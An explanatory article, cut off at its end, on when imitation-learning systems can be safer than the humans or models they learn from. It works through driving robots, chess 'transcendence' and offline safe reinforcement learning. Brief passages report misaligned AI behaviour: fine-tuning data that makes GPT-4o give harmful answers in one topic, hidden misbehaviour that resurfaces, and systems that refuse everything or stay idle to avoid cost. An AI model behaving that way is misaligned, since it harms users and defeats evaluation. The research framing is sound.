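# When a learner can become safer than the demonstrators it learned from

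## What would it mean for a learner to be safer than its demonstrators?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. It suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can specify, such as steering through a crowd, gripping a wet cup or answering a rude email. But the people in the recordings make mistakes, some of them dangerous, and a system trained on their behaviour would normally be expected to make the same mistakes at about the same rate. Under some conditions it does better. Finding those conditions requires first defining "safer than the people it learned from", which can mean at least nine different things, because there are three ways to measure harm and, for each, three choices of whom to compare with.

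### A robot and its drivers

Coco Robotics, whose wheeled robots travel the pavements of several US cities, has recorded human operators steering them remotely. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 3,040 of these recordings, each a minute long, and trained a driving system on most of them.

Each operator is a demonstrator, meaning a person (or, in other settings, a model) whose recorded behaviour is used as training data. The learner is the system trained on those recordings. The robot's state is everything relevant about its situation at a given moment, such as its position, its speed and the pedestrian three metres ahead. In each state it takes an action, such as slowing down or bearing left. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it can describe a human operator as well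 as a robot. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one recorded run from start to finish.

Two numbers score a trajectory. Reward measures how well the robot does its job, including whether it arrives and how soon. Cost measures harm or rule-breaking, such as a collision, a wheel on the grass or a near miss, and someone has to decide which events count. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), cost begins when the robot comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and the run ends at a smaller collision distance, so near misses add to the cost during training before any crash.

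Reward and cost often conflict. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) had a single operator drive a mobile robot in two styles, fast with possible safety violations and slow without them. Neither set of runs is better on both reward and cost.

### Three meanings of "safer"

If C is the total cost of one trip, a learner could be safer than its demonstrators by having a lower average cost over many trips (E[C]), a smaller share of trips with any unsafe event (P(C > 0)), or a less costly worst trip. These measures can rank the learner and its demonstrators differently, as some invented numbers show.

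| | What happens | Average cost | Trips with any unsafe event | Worst trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | cost of 2 on 10% of trips | 0.20 | 10% | 2 |
| Learner A | cost of 30 on 1% of trips | 0.30 | 1% | 30 |
| Learner B | cost of 3 on 5% of trips | 0.15 | 5% | 3 |

Learner A looks excellent on 99 trips in 100 and has the fewest incidents of the three, but the remaining trip is bad enough to make it the most harmful on average. Learner B causes less harm on average than the human drivers and has incidents less often, but it sometimes does something worse than they ever do.

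In most research on safe reinforcement learning (learning from scores, usually by trial and error), the learner must collect as much expected reward as it can while keeping its expected cost, an average over trips, under a fixed limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a limit guarantees nothing about any single trip. *SteinGate* (2026) adds that a policy can meet the limit by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe trips. Learner A would do this under any limit above 0.30.

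The literal worst case is awkward too, since any possible accident counts in full, however unlikely it is. A common compromise is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few per cent of trips, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes for uses from robot collisions to share portfolios. The choice of percentage can change which policy counts as safer. Over the worst 1% of trips, the human drivers average 2 and Learner B averages 3. Over the worst 10%, the drivers still average 2 but Learner B averages 1.5, because half of its trips in that group are harmless.

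### Safer than which demonstrator?

Coco has many operators, and they are not equally careful. Suppose that every trip includes one road crossing and one crowded stretch, and that three drivers have these (again invented) records:

| Unsafe events per 1,000 trips | At crossings | In crowds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Driver 2 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Driver 3 | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The average demonstrator has 14 unsafe events. The safest single demonstrator, Driver 1, has 10. A composite driver who copies the safest demonstrator in each situation, handling crossings like Driver 1 and crowds like Driver 2, would have 7.

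A learner with 12 events is safer than the average demonstrator and less safe than the best one. Its makers could truthfully say that it outperforms their human drivers on average, but the public would be safer if Driver 1 drove every car. A learner with 8 events is safer than every individual driver, but somewhere on the route it still does worse than one of the drivers it learned from. To get below 7, it would have to handle some situation more safely than any of the three drivers did.

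Even the average depends on how the drivers are weighted. If Driver 3 supplied 80% of the recordings and the others 10% each, the average over recordings is 16.8, whereas weighting the drivers equally gives 14. The composite driver also assumes that the pieces fit together. Driver 2 may do well in crowds only because of a slow approach, which Driver 1 never makes. Combining parts of different trajectories into a course that nobody followed from start to finish is called stitching, and it works only when each part leads into the next.

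### Why copying stops at the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It chooses the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe it as a standard approach in robotics and note that nearly all leading robot policies now predict a short sequence of actions at a time.

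That sum treats good and bad actions alike. If an operator cuts across a driveway without looking one time in twenty, a perfect clone does the same one time in twenty. It produces the same trajectories with the same frequencies, so it matches the operator on average cost, frequency of unsafe events and worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) accordingly measures success by the gap between the learner and the demonstrator, who may be far from optimal. With several demonstrators of uneven quality, the clone's natural target is the average over recordings, 16.8 in the example above.

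More data of the same kind makes the copy more exact but not safer. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, proved a bound on how far such a copy falls short of the best possible policy. Part of the bound shrinks as recordings accumulate. The rest depends on how far the recorded behaviour departs from the best behaviour, and more recordings don't reduce it.

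### How small errors grow

So a clone can be no safer than its demonstrator, and real clones tend to be somewhat less safe because their copying errors compound. A slightly late turn leaves the robot with one wheel near the grass. The operators seldom let that happen, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do next, which makes the robot's next action more likely to be wrong too. In Coco's logs, He and colleagues found mostly straightforward driving and hardly any recoveries from near-failure. When they added synthetic footage of the robot drifting and recovering, the system's error in predicting a recovery path one second ahead fell by about 30%.

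Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound. Let ε be the probability that the clone errs in a state drawn from the demonstrator's own runs, let T be the number of steps, and let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. With J for expected total cost,

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because a run has T chances to slip, and each slip can spoil up to T remaining steps. At five decisions a second, a one-minute run has 300 steps. If the clone errs once in 1,000 steps, simple counting gives 0.3 slips per run, but the bound allows for 90 units of extra cost out of a possible 300. This is a worst case, but some tasks do reach it.

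Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in every state the learner reaches, and trains again on the enlarged data. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at an added cost of at most u, the learner's extra cost grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits.

Researchers disagree about how much compounding matters in practice. Foster and colleagues showed that the performance gap between a clone and its demonstrator need grow only in proportion to T if the clone is trained with the logarithmic score above, the demonstrator is deterministic and the model can represent it. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) support this, since errors grew with the length of the task mainly because the learner could not represent the expert, and less because data ran short. Cloning is harder in robotics, where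 actions are often continuous quantities such as a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth deterministic clone can then make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. They also found ways to avoid this, including sufficiently varied demonstrations and policies that commit to several actions at once. On the evidence so far, a modern clone with good data is probably slightly less safe than its demonstrators.

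A learner can also be much less safe than its demonstrator. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) built a small grid world in which an expert policy enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%. They trained a learner on 10,000 of the expert's runs, none of which entered an unsafe cell, yet the learner's probability of entering one was 82.6%. The learner inferred a reward from the runs and pursued it instead of cloning the expert's actions, but a cloning learner would have the same kind of data. This expert would not produce 10,000 safe runs by luck, so the runs were selected, much as people tend to record their successes. They showed where the goal was but gave no sign that certain cells were dangerous, so the learner walked through those cells.

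### What has to be added to copying

A learner that ends up safer than its demonstrators needs something beyond the prediction of their actions. There are six main candidates.

- A different way of choosing outputs, such as always taking the most probable action, can drop an operator's occasional lapses.
- Cost labels let training favour the harmless parts of the data, whether people supply the labels directly or the method infers them from runs marked as undesirable, as in *OSIL* (2026).
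- Comparisons teach which of two behaviours is better: He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Alignment*, trained a sidewalk robot to prefer its human supervisor's corrections to its own plans, and the supervisor then had to step in 52.1% less often per distance travelled.
- A filter removes unsafe material before training.
- Several sources can make up for one another's faults, as when Seo and colleagues taught their robot to follow the operator's fast runs only where the actions also resembled those in the careful ones.
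- Prior knowledge, such as what a language model has absorbed about accidents before it sees any demonstration, may lead a learner to recognise a mistake as a mistake.

### Why better performance does not settle the matter

Learners have outperformed their demonstrators at tasks for years. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained a system to drive in video games using flawed demonstrations, rewards and practice, and it surpassed the demonstrator's performance. Their reward increases with speed along the lane but is −10 on any step when the car takes damage. A car that gains enough from speed can therefore outscore its demonstrator while crashing more often. Nothing suggests that theirs did, but we can't rule it out from the score alone.

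Guarantees that a copier stays near its demonstrators also apply to safety, because the bound that Ross and colleagues state holds for any cost between 0 and 1 per step. But a guarantee that a learner will surpass its demonstrators applies to safety only if the learner is improving the safety cost itself.

Harms are also rare, which makes them hard to learn from and hard to measure. Every recorded trip shows how to arrive, but if a serious accident happens once in 1,000 trips, 500 recorded trips will include no accident about 61% of the time. Testing has the same problem. The robot that Seo and colleagues trained completed ten trials with no violations, while a clone trained only on the careful runs spent 3.81% of its time steps too close to an obstacle. The difference is encouraging, but a robot that has an unsafe run one time in four would still complete ten trials cleanly about 6% of the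 time.

A learner can also lower its cost by doing nothing. A robot that never leaves the depot scores perfectly on all three measures of safety. Milder versions of this problem appear throughout the research. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that a rival method restricted its policy so tightly that it failed complex manipulation tasks. In simulated driving, Seo and colleagues tested two methods that had an average cost of 0.04, against a permitted limit of 1, and an average task score of 0.23. A clone of the high-scoring drivers scored 0.76, at a cost of 1.68.

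Defining safety too narrowly can similarly make a learner look better than it is. In one simulated sidewalk test by He and colleagues, the method with the fewest collisions hit something in 13% of trials, compared with 43% for the basic copier. But that method also left the pavement in 73% of trials and reached its destination in 14%.

A fair comparison therefore reports reward next to cost, or compares costs only among learners that finish the same share of their trips. A chatbot that declines every request likewise gives no harmful answers, but it gives no useful ones either. Inaction can also be unsafe, for example if the delivery robot stops halfway over a crossing.

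## Can a learner that only copies end up safer than those it copies?

The easiest addition to copying is to change how the trained learner chooses actions, which requires no cost labels, comparisons or new data. This can make the learner better than every demonstrator if they mostly make different mistakes, but worse than every demonstrator if they make the same ones.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give the formal account in *Transcendence*, their term for a model outperforming the best of the people who produced its training data. They wanted to explain skill and tested the theory on chess, but their theorems hold for any score that depends on the situation and the action. The negative of cost is such a score, so the theorems also apply to safety wherever their assumptions hold.

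### Why an exact copy never beats the best demonstrator

Suppose there are k demonstrators, and demonstrator i responds to situation x with action y with probability fᵢ(y | x). Chance decides which of them responds to each recorded situation, with equal odds. The learner has unlimited data and fits it perfectly, so it ends up with the average of the demonstrators:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x).

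Let R(f) be the expected reward of behaving like f over some set of test situations. Transcendence means that the learner's R is higher than the highest R among the demonstrators. Proposition 1 rules this out for a learner that samples its actions straight from f̄, and the proof is one line:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

The equality holds because expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, and the inequality holds because an average can't exceed its largest member. Likewise, the copy's expected cost is the average of the demonstrators' costs, so it can't be lower than the safest demonstrator's. For the three drivers in the earlier table, that average is 14 unsafe events per 1,000 trips, compared with 10 for Driver 1.

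The proof takes the test situations as given, so it covers single decisions but not how errors compound over a whole trip.

### What low temperature changes

Temperature, written τ, is a setting applied when the trained model picks an action. The sampler usually raises each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.) At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. A perfect clone of the operator who cuts across a driveway one time in twenty does so 5% of the time at τ = 1, about 0.3% of the time at τ = 0.5, and almost never at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the model always takes its most probable action.

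By Proposition 2, sampling at any sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the most probable action does. The result therefore depends on whether the most common action is a good one. Zhang and colleagues describe taking the most common action as a majority vote among the demonstrators, but it is a plurality vote. The difference matters a lot for safety, because an action can win a plurality with far less than half of the total.

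Proposition 3 covers a single noisy demonstrator, who picks at random from all the available actions with probability ρ and otherwise picks the best one. For any ρ below 1, the demonstrator chooses the best action more often than any particular wrong one. With ten actions and ρ = 0.9, the demonstrator chooses correctly 19% of the time and makes each particular mistake 9% of the time. A low-temperature learner that copied this demonstrator would be right every time, even though the demonstrator is wrong 81% of the time. This works only because the mistakes are spread evenly, so no single mistake is as common as the best action.

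Proposition 4 covers several demonstrators, each perfect in one region and random everywhere else. With five demonstrators and ten actions, the right action makes up 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/10) = 28% of the demonstrations in each region, and each wrong action makes up 8%. A learner that picks the most common action is therefore perfect in every region, even though nobody labelled which demonstrator was perfect where.

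The demonstrators needn't behave randomly, either. Suppose two operators each stop for a bollard 40% of the time, and otherwise one clips it on the left and the other clips it on the right. Their average is 40% stopping, 30% clipping left and 30% clipping right. A low-temperature copy of that average stops every time, though both operators hit the bollard 60% of the time.

### The chess experiment

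To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained one network only on games by players rated at most 1000, and set the limit at 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. Each learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board position, the rules or any ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, forfeiting any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

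At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 networks both played at a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The 1500 network didn't surpass its sources at all.

The gains were concentrated in a few positions. When the 1000 network played Stockfish's lowest level, low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder gets only a small share of the probability, and low temperature removes it. This pattern is the experiment's most suggestive result for safety, because many accidents are also rare bad moments in otherwise ordinary runs.

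Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 network failed to improve because its data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000, because the remaining mistakes are more systematic. They measured how varied the recorded moves were in common positions and found less variety at each higher rating limit. That fits their explanation, but the explanation rests on three networks, and the measure leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. Two networks with quite different teachers also ended at about the same level, which would also happen if a network of this size, playing without a board, couldn't get much past 1500.

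A simpler simulation supports the diversity explanation more directly. Five noisy labellers sorted points into ten classes. The learner beat the best labeller when the labellers differed a lot and the temperature was low.

### Facts that hardly anyone knows

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs written by simulated experts whose errors they could control. The paragraphs were about a large network of facts in which the researchers had replaced the names with fictional ones. Each expert had the correct answer for a fixed fraction of the facts and a false but plausible answer for the rest, such as the wrong country for someone's birthplace.

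With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it stayed near 20%. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer while the other 80 split among many wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common. Abreu and colleagues call this skill denoising.

They also described skill selection, which works even at temperature 1. Proposition 1 assumed that every demonstrator was equally likely to supply each situation. In practice, lawyers write more about law than chemists do. Let g(a | x) be the probability that situation x comes from demonstrator a, and let rₓ(fₐ) be a's expected reward there. For a copy of two demonstrators, a and b, to beat both, Theorem 2.1 requires that

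E[(rₓ(fₐ) − rₓ(f_b)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0.

For the learner to beat both demonstrators, a and b, each demonstrator must tend to supply more of the data where they are the better of the two. The proof adds the inequality for beating a to the one for beating b. The condition is necessary but not always sufficient.

In the driving example, the copy's safety depends heavily on which driver supplies more of the data for each situation. In the earlier table, Driver 1 was safer at crossings (2 unsafe events against 9) and Driver 2 was safer in crowds (5 against 8). If they supply equal amounts of both kinds of data, the copy has 12 unsafe events, which is worse than Driver 1's total of 10. If Driver 1 supplies 90% of the crossing data and Driver 2 supplies 90% of the crowd data, the copy has 8 and is safer than either driver. If those shares are reversed, it has 16 and is more dangerous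 than either.

The reversed case is plausible. Careful drivers may avoid the worst crossing in town, so that most recordings of it come from careless drivers. Unlike expertise, which usually draws people towards a subject, caution often keeps people away from a hazard.

In the selection experiments, experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts could produce a nearly perfect model if there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Skill generalization, in which the model must combine facts that no single expert knows, was harder. A larger model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Its score rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

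### Independent mistakes and shared ones

Neither experiment measured safety. Chess blunders harm nobody, and every wrong birthplace counts the same. The argument applies to safety only if unsafe actions are scattered the way weak players' blunders are.

When they are, the benefit is large. Suppose that five demonstrators each act unsafely in 20% of situations, independently of one another, and that every situation offers one safe action and one unsafe one. A low-temperature learner then errs only where at least three of the five do:

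10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058.

So the learner is unsafe in 5.8% of situations, while each demonstrator and an exact copy of the group are unsafe in 20%. With 21 demonstrators, the learner is unsafe in about 0.1%. But voting also amplifies bad judgement. If each of the five demonstrators were unsafe in 60% of situations, the learner would be unsafe in 68%.

Shared mistakes weaken all of this. If ρ is now the correlation between any two demonstrators' errors, n of them are worth only about

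n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten. The formula comes from the variance of the vote share, which, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also shows, stops shrinking as voters are added.

A limited number of effective voters might still be enough, but situations that mislead nearly everyone are a worse problem. *Odds Law* proves that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 5% of driveways look empty from the robot's camera when they aren't, every operator using that camera will misjudge them, and adding a thousand more operators won't help.

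Language models increasingly serve as demonstrators, and their mistakes coincide very often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Low temperature takes a vote inside a single model rather than across several, but shared errors defeat both kinds of vote.

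Human demonstrators probably share their unsafe habits more than their clumsy mistakes. Drivers fumble turns by accident and in different ways, but rolling through a quiet stop line saves time for any driver. If 60% of drivers roll through, an exact copy will do so 60% of the time, and a low-temperature copy will always do so.

Even where voting reduces the number of mistakes, it can increase the harm, because the result depends on how many demonstrators chose an action and not on how bad the consequences would be. Suppose 95% of situations are easy, and every demonstrator errs in 10% of them, with each mistake causing 1 unit of harm. The other 5% are hard, and every demonstrator errs in 60% of them, with each mistake causing 10 units. An exact copy errs in 12.5% of all situations and causes an average of 0.395 units of harm per situation. A low-temperature copy never errs in the easy situations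 and always errs in the hard ones, so it errs in only 5% of all situations but causes an average of 0.5 units.

### Many safe actions, one unsafe action

Low temperature can fail even when most of the demonstrations are safe. Suppose a delivery robot comes up behind a slow pedestrian. In the recordings, the operator waits 20% of the time, passes widely on the left 20% of the time, passes widely on the right 20% of the time, and squeezes past the other 40%. The first three actions are safe and together make up 60% of the recordings, but squeezing past is the most common single action.

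An exact copy squeezes past 40% of the time. The figure rises to 57% at τ = 0.5 and 99.7% at τ = 0.1, and it approaches 100% as τ approaches 0. The same setting that eliminated the operator's lapses at the driveway here turns a minority habit into the robot's only behaviour. The problem gets worse as the number of safe options grows. With ten equally common safe actions, an unsafe action that makes up just 10% of the data is still the most common single action, because each safe one makes up only 9%.

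Language models have a well-known version of this problem. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even though they mean the same thing, so a correct answer with several wordings can lose to a wrong answer with only one wording.

The same arithmetic favours safety when the safe response is the standardised one. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of the 91 refusals that one model gave to harmful requests at temperature 0 began with the same four words. When refusals are worded so consistently, low temperature preserves them, and the danger comes from high temperature, which weakened the model's internal signs of refusal. That model was more than a copier, because its developers had trained it to refuse, but the same reasoning applies to a learner that only copies. If operators all respond to doubt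 by stopping, a low-temperature learner can converge on stopping. The alternative is to group actions into safe and unsafe before counting votes, but then somebody has to know which actions are safe, and the learner is no longer only copying.

So advice to collect diverse data is ambiguous, because a low-temperature learner benefits when demonstrators make different mistakes but can do worse when they choose different good actions. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) found a related tension when it varied the shapes of the paths that people demonstrated to a robot arm. With too little variety, the robot could not recover when it started from an unfamiliar position, but extra variety made the right path ambiguous. For a robot model with extensive prior training, more variety only made performance worse.

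### What happens when researchers measure harm

Nobody appears to have run a version of the chess experiment that measures accidents instead of ratings, with several demonstrators of known safety, one learner that copies them, and a range of temperatures. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on advice about code, money, health and law, varying the share of correct advice from 10% to 90%. Tested at temperature 0, the models were much safer when more than around 50% of the advice was correct. This is weak evidence that the models learned whichever kind of advice was in the majority. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happens when 10–25% of the data is wrong, reporting no effect on moral alignment in one place and a tenfold rise in dangerous outputs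 in another. GPT-4o also had considerable prior knowledge of these subjects, which may have corrected for wrong advice in the data. The original model, without fine-tuning, was safer than nearly all of the fine-tuned ones.

Data that is mostly safe overall can also be mostly unsafe on one topic. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% poisonous. All of the poisonous recipes and none of the harmless ones were for fish or seafood. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. When the researchers asked the same question about the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were harmful, and when they asked about boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

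We should expect this from the theory, because the learner fits a separate average for each situation. All the demonstrations about fish were unsafe. More surprisingly, the harm spread from recipes to anything connected with the sea. Dubiński and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. A lower temperature would probably have removed many of these answers, since they were in the minority, but it wouldn't have made the fish recipes safer.

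Ordinary tests can miss misbehaviour that remains after a model is trained on harmless examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the broad misbehaviour of a model that had learned to write insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on up to 10,000 harmless examples and could still bring the misbehaviour back by asking for answers formatted as code.

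Safe behaviour may also be harder to carry over to new tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained a simulated drone to copy either a teacher that avoided danger zones or one that flew straight to its target. The drone copied both about equally well on familiar targets, but on new ones its error was 145 with the cautious teacher and 25 with the other. This error measures distance from the teacher's actions, not crashes. Still, a learner that copies a mixture of the two teachers might well stop avoiding danger on new tasks while it can still fly to its target.

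Driving offers the most direct measurements of harm, and the results for pure copying are discouraging. Good demonstrations can outweigh individual mistakes only where there are enough of them, and the most dangerous moments have few. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a cloned driver rear-ended a car that was slowing to a stop, because the driver's training data contained too few of the moments before such a stop.

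Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested a leading imitation model in nine-second simulated scenes. It caused a collision in 12.5% of scenes after learning from 30 minutes of human driving, and in 1.6% after learning from 52 days, with some extra training to keep it close to the recorded behaviour. The lower rate is still about one collision every nine and a half minutes, far more than human drivers cause, although the recorded traffic around the car couldn't react to it as real traffic would. Of the models tested, this one scored highest on resemblance to human driving.

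A driving system that practised against copies of itself, with a penalty for crashing and no human data, caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes. When Cornelisse and colleagues also trained it to stay close to a model that imitated just 30 minutes of human driving, the collision rate fell to about 0.7%. In a closer analysis of the crashes, the share above 15 miles an hour, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

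## Can safe behaviour be assembled from demonstrations that are each unsafe somewhere?

A low-temperature copier drops an unsafe action only where some other action is more common. A learner that also has cost labels can choose the safe action even where most demonstrators did not. It can then combine safe steps from different demonstrators into a sequence that none of them performed.

### Two junctions

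Suppose two operators each steer a delivery robot across two junctions with a stretch of pavement between them. At each junction, the operator can wait for a gap, which carries a penalty of 0, or cross at once, which carries a penalty of 1. On the pavement, both operators bring the robot to the same spot at the same speed, so their trips share a state.

| | First junction | Pavement | Second junction | Total cost |
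|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | waits (0) | same state | crosses at once (1) | 1 |
| Operator B | crosses at once (1) | same state | waits (0) | 1 |
| Stitched trip | waits (0) | same state | waits (0) | 0 |

Nobody has driven the trip in the last row, but the recordings contain every action it needs. The learner can find it by starting at the end and working backwards. Let Q(s, a) be the lowest total cost that can follow from taking action a in state s, using only recorded actions from then on:

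Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + min Q(s′, a′).

Here c(s, a) is the cost of the step itself, s′ is the next state, and the minimum is over the actions a′ that at least one demonstrator took in s′.

1. The trip ends after the second junction, so Q there is just the cost of the step: 0 for waiting and 1 for crossing at once. The best available is 0.
2. On the pavement the only action is to drive on. It costs 0 and leads to a state whose best value is 0, so Q is 0.
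3. At the first junction, waiting costs 0 + 0 = 0 and crossing at once costs 1 + 0 = 1.

A policy that picks the action with the lowest Q in each state waits at both junctions. This is possible because both operators' trips include the same pavement. From there, operator A's trip incurred a cost of 1, but the calculation uses only the lowest-cost recorded continuation, which is operator B's.

Behaviour cloning doesn't produce a learner that is reliably safe at both junctions. With equal numbers of recordings from A and B, a clone that looks only at the current state waits half the time at each junction. A quarter of its trips are safe throughout, and another quarter are unsafe at both junctions, which neither operator's trips ever were. It averages one unsafe junction per trip, the same as each operator. Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. If A supplied 51% of the recordings, the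 most common action at each junction would be A's, and the learner would behave just like A.

Selecting whole trajectories fails for a different reason. Both trips have a cost of 1, so neither is better to copy. A filter that requires a cost of 0 discards everything, and one that allows a cost of 1 keeps everything.

### Clean trajectories run out quickly

The problem gets much worse on trips with more than two junctions. If an operator has a 5% chance of acting unsafely at each of 100 steps, independently, the chance of a clean trip is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Out of 10,000 recordings, about 59 would be clean, even though 95% of the actions at every step are safe. At 300 steps, about one trip in five million would be clean.

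Stitching needs far less data. If three recordings pass through the same 100 states, the chance that all three operators act unsafely at a given step is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. There is therefore a 98.8% chance that every step has a safe action in at least one recording, but only a 1.8% chance that at least one of the three recordings is safe from start to finish.

A low-temperature copier could also do well in that example, but not where most operators share a bad habit. Stitching can still work there. If operators act unsafely 60% of the time, 20 recordings give a 99.6% chance that every step has a safe action in at least one recording.

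These figures are generous because they assume that unsafe actions are independent and that operators reach the same states whatever they did earlier. On real trips, different actions lead to different states, and careful operators complete more trips without an unsafe action than they would if unsafe actions were independent.

### Maximising reward under a cost limit

Most methods that learn from cost labels tackle the constrained problem described earlier. For a policy π, with reward r and cost c at each step and a cost limit κ, the learner must

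maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ κ.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must find a policy π from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without trying anything new. Most methods therefore also require π to stay close to what the demonstrators did.

One standard technique maximises reward minus λ times cost, and raises λ while the expected cost exceeds the limit. Suppose that crossing at once saves 10 seconds at the first junction and 30 seconds at the second. If λ is 20 seconds per unit of cost, the learner waits at the first junction and rushes the second, as operator A does. If λ is 40, it waits at both.

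A learner that meets its cost limit isn't necessarily safer than its demonstrators. Operator A, for example, already meets a limit of 1. Meeting the limit is evidence that the learner is safer than the demonstrators only if the limit is lower than their own costs.

### Working backwards with a neural network

Value-based methods do the two-junction calculation on real data, using a neural network instead of the table of Q values. The network estimates the cost of every action, including actions nobody took. Suppose no operator ever crossed diagonally, and the network wrongly estimates the cost of doing so at −0.3. The minimum then selects the diagonal crossing, and the error spreads to every earlier state. To counter this, designers penalise unfamiliar actions or take the minimum only over recorded ones.

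Crashes far in the future can also be hard to detect, because many methods shrink future penalties by a constant factor per step to keep the sums finite. With a factor of 0.99, a crash 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of a crash now, so a small error in the network can hide it.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids the shrinking by replacing costs with yes-or-no labels. The method starts with every state without a violation and discards states in rounds. In each round, a recorded step is labelled 1 if it caused no violation and led to a state kept in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A network estimates the probability of label 1 in each state, and the method discards states where this falls below a threshold. After k rounds, the remaining states should be those from which the robot can stay safe for k more steps. In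 the example, the approach to the second junction remains because operator B waited there, whatever operator A did.

The labels attach to single steps, so the method doesn't need a clean trajectory. Wang and Zhang prove a version of this. Take a group of safe states, and suppose that in each of them the demonstrators had at least probability α of taking an action that caused no violation and kept them in the group. If every action has a fixed outcome and the network's errors are small compared with α, the surviving set includes the whole group and no state from which a violation is unavoidable. In the two-junction example α is 0.5. (What the data must contain more generally is a question about coverage, which has its own theory.)

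If the network wrongly keeps a dangerous state, a later round can still remove it, but wrongly discarding a safe state is permanent. It may also cause earlier states to be discarded, because steps leading to the discarded state are now labelled 0. The method therefore protects a state from removal if the recordings show a long enough run of safe steps after it.

When the robot is running, a cloned policy proposes actions, a second pair of networks checks them, and a fallback chooses among other candidates if a proposed action fails the check. On all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, the average safety penalty stayed within the limit, and it was the lowest overall among the methods Wang and Zhang compared.

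### Why sequence models stitch poorly

Sequence models take an approach closer to copying. The best-known one for this problem is the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), from 2023. In training, each recorded step is labelled with the total reward and total cost over the rest of its trajectory, and the model learns to predict the action from the state and these two totals. At test time, the user specifies a high reward and a low cost, and the model produces the actions that went with such totals in the recordings.

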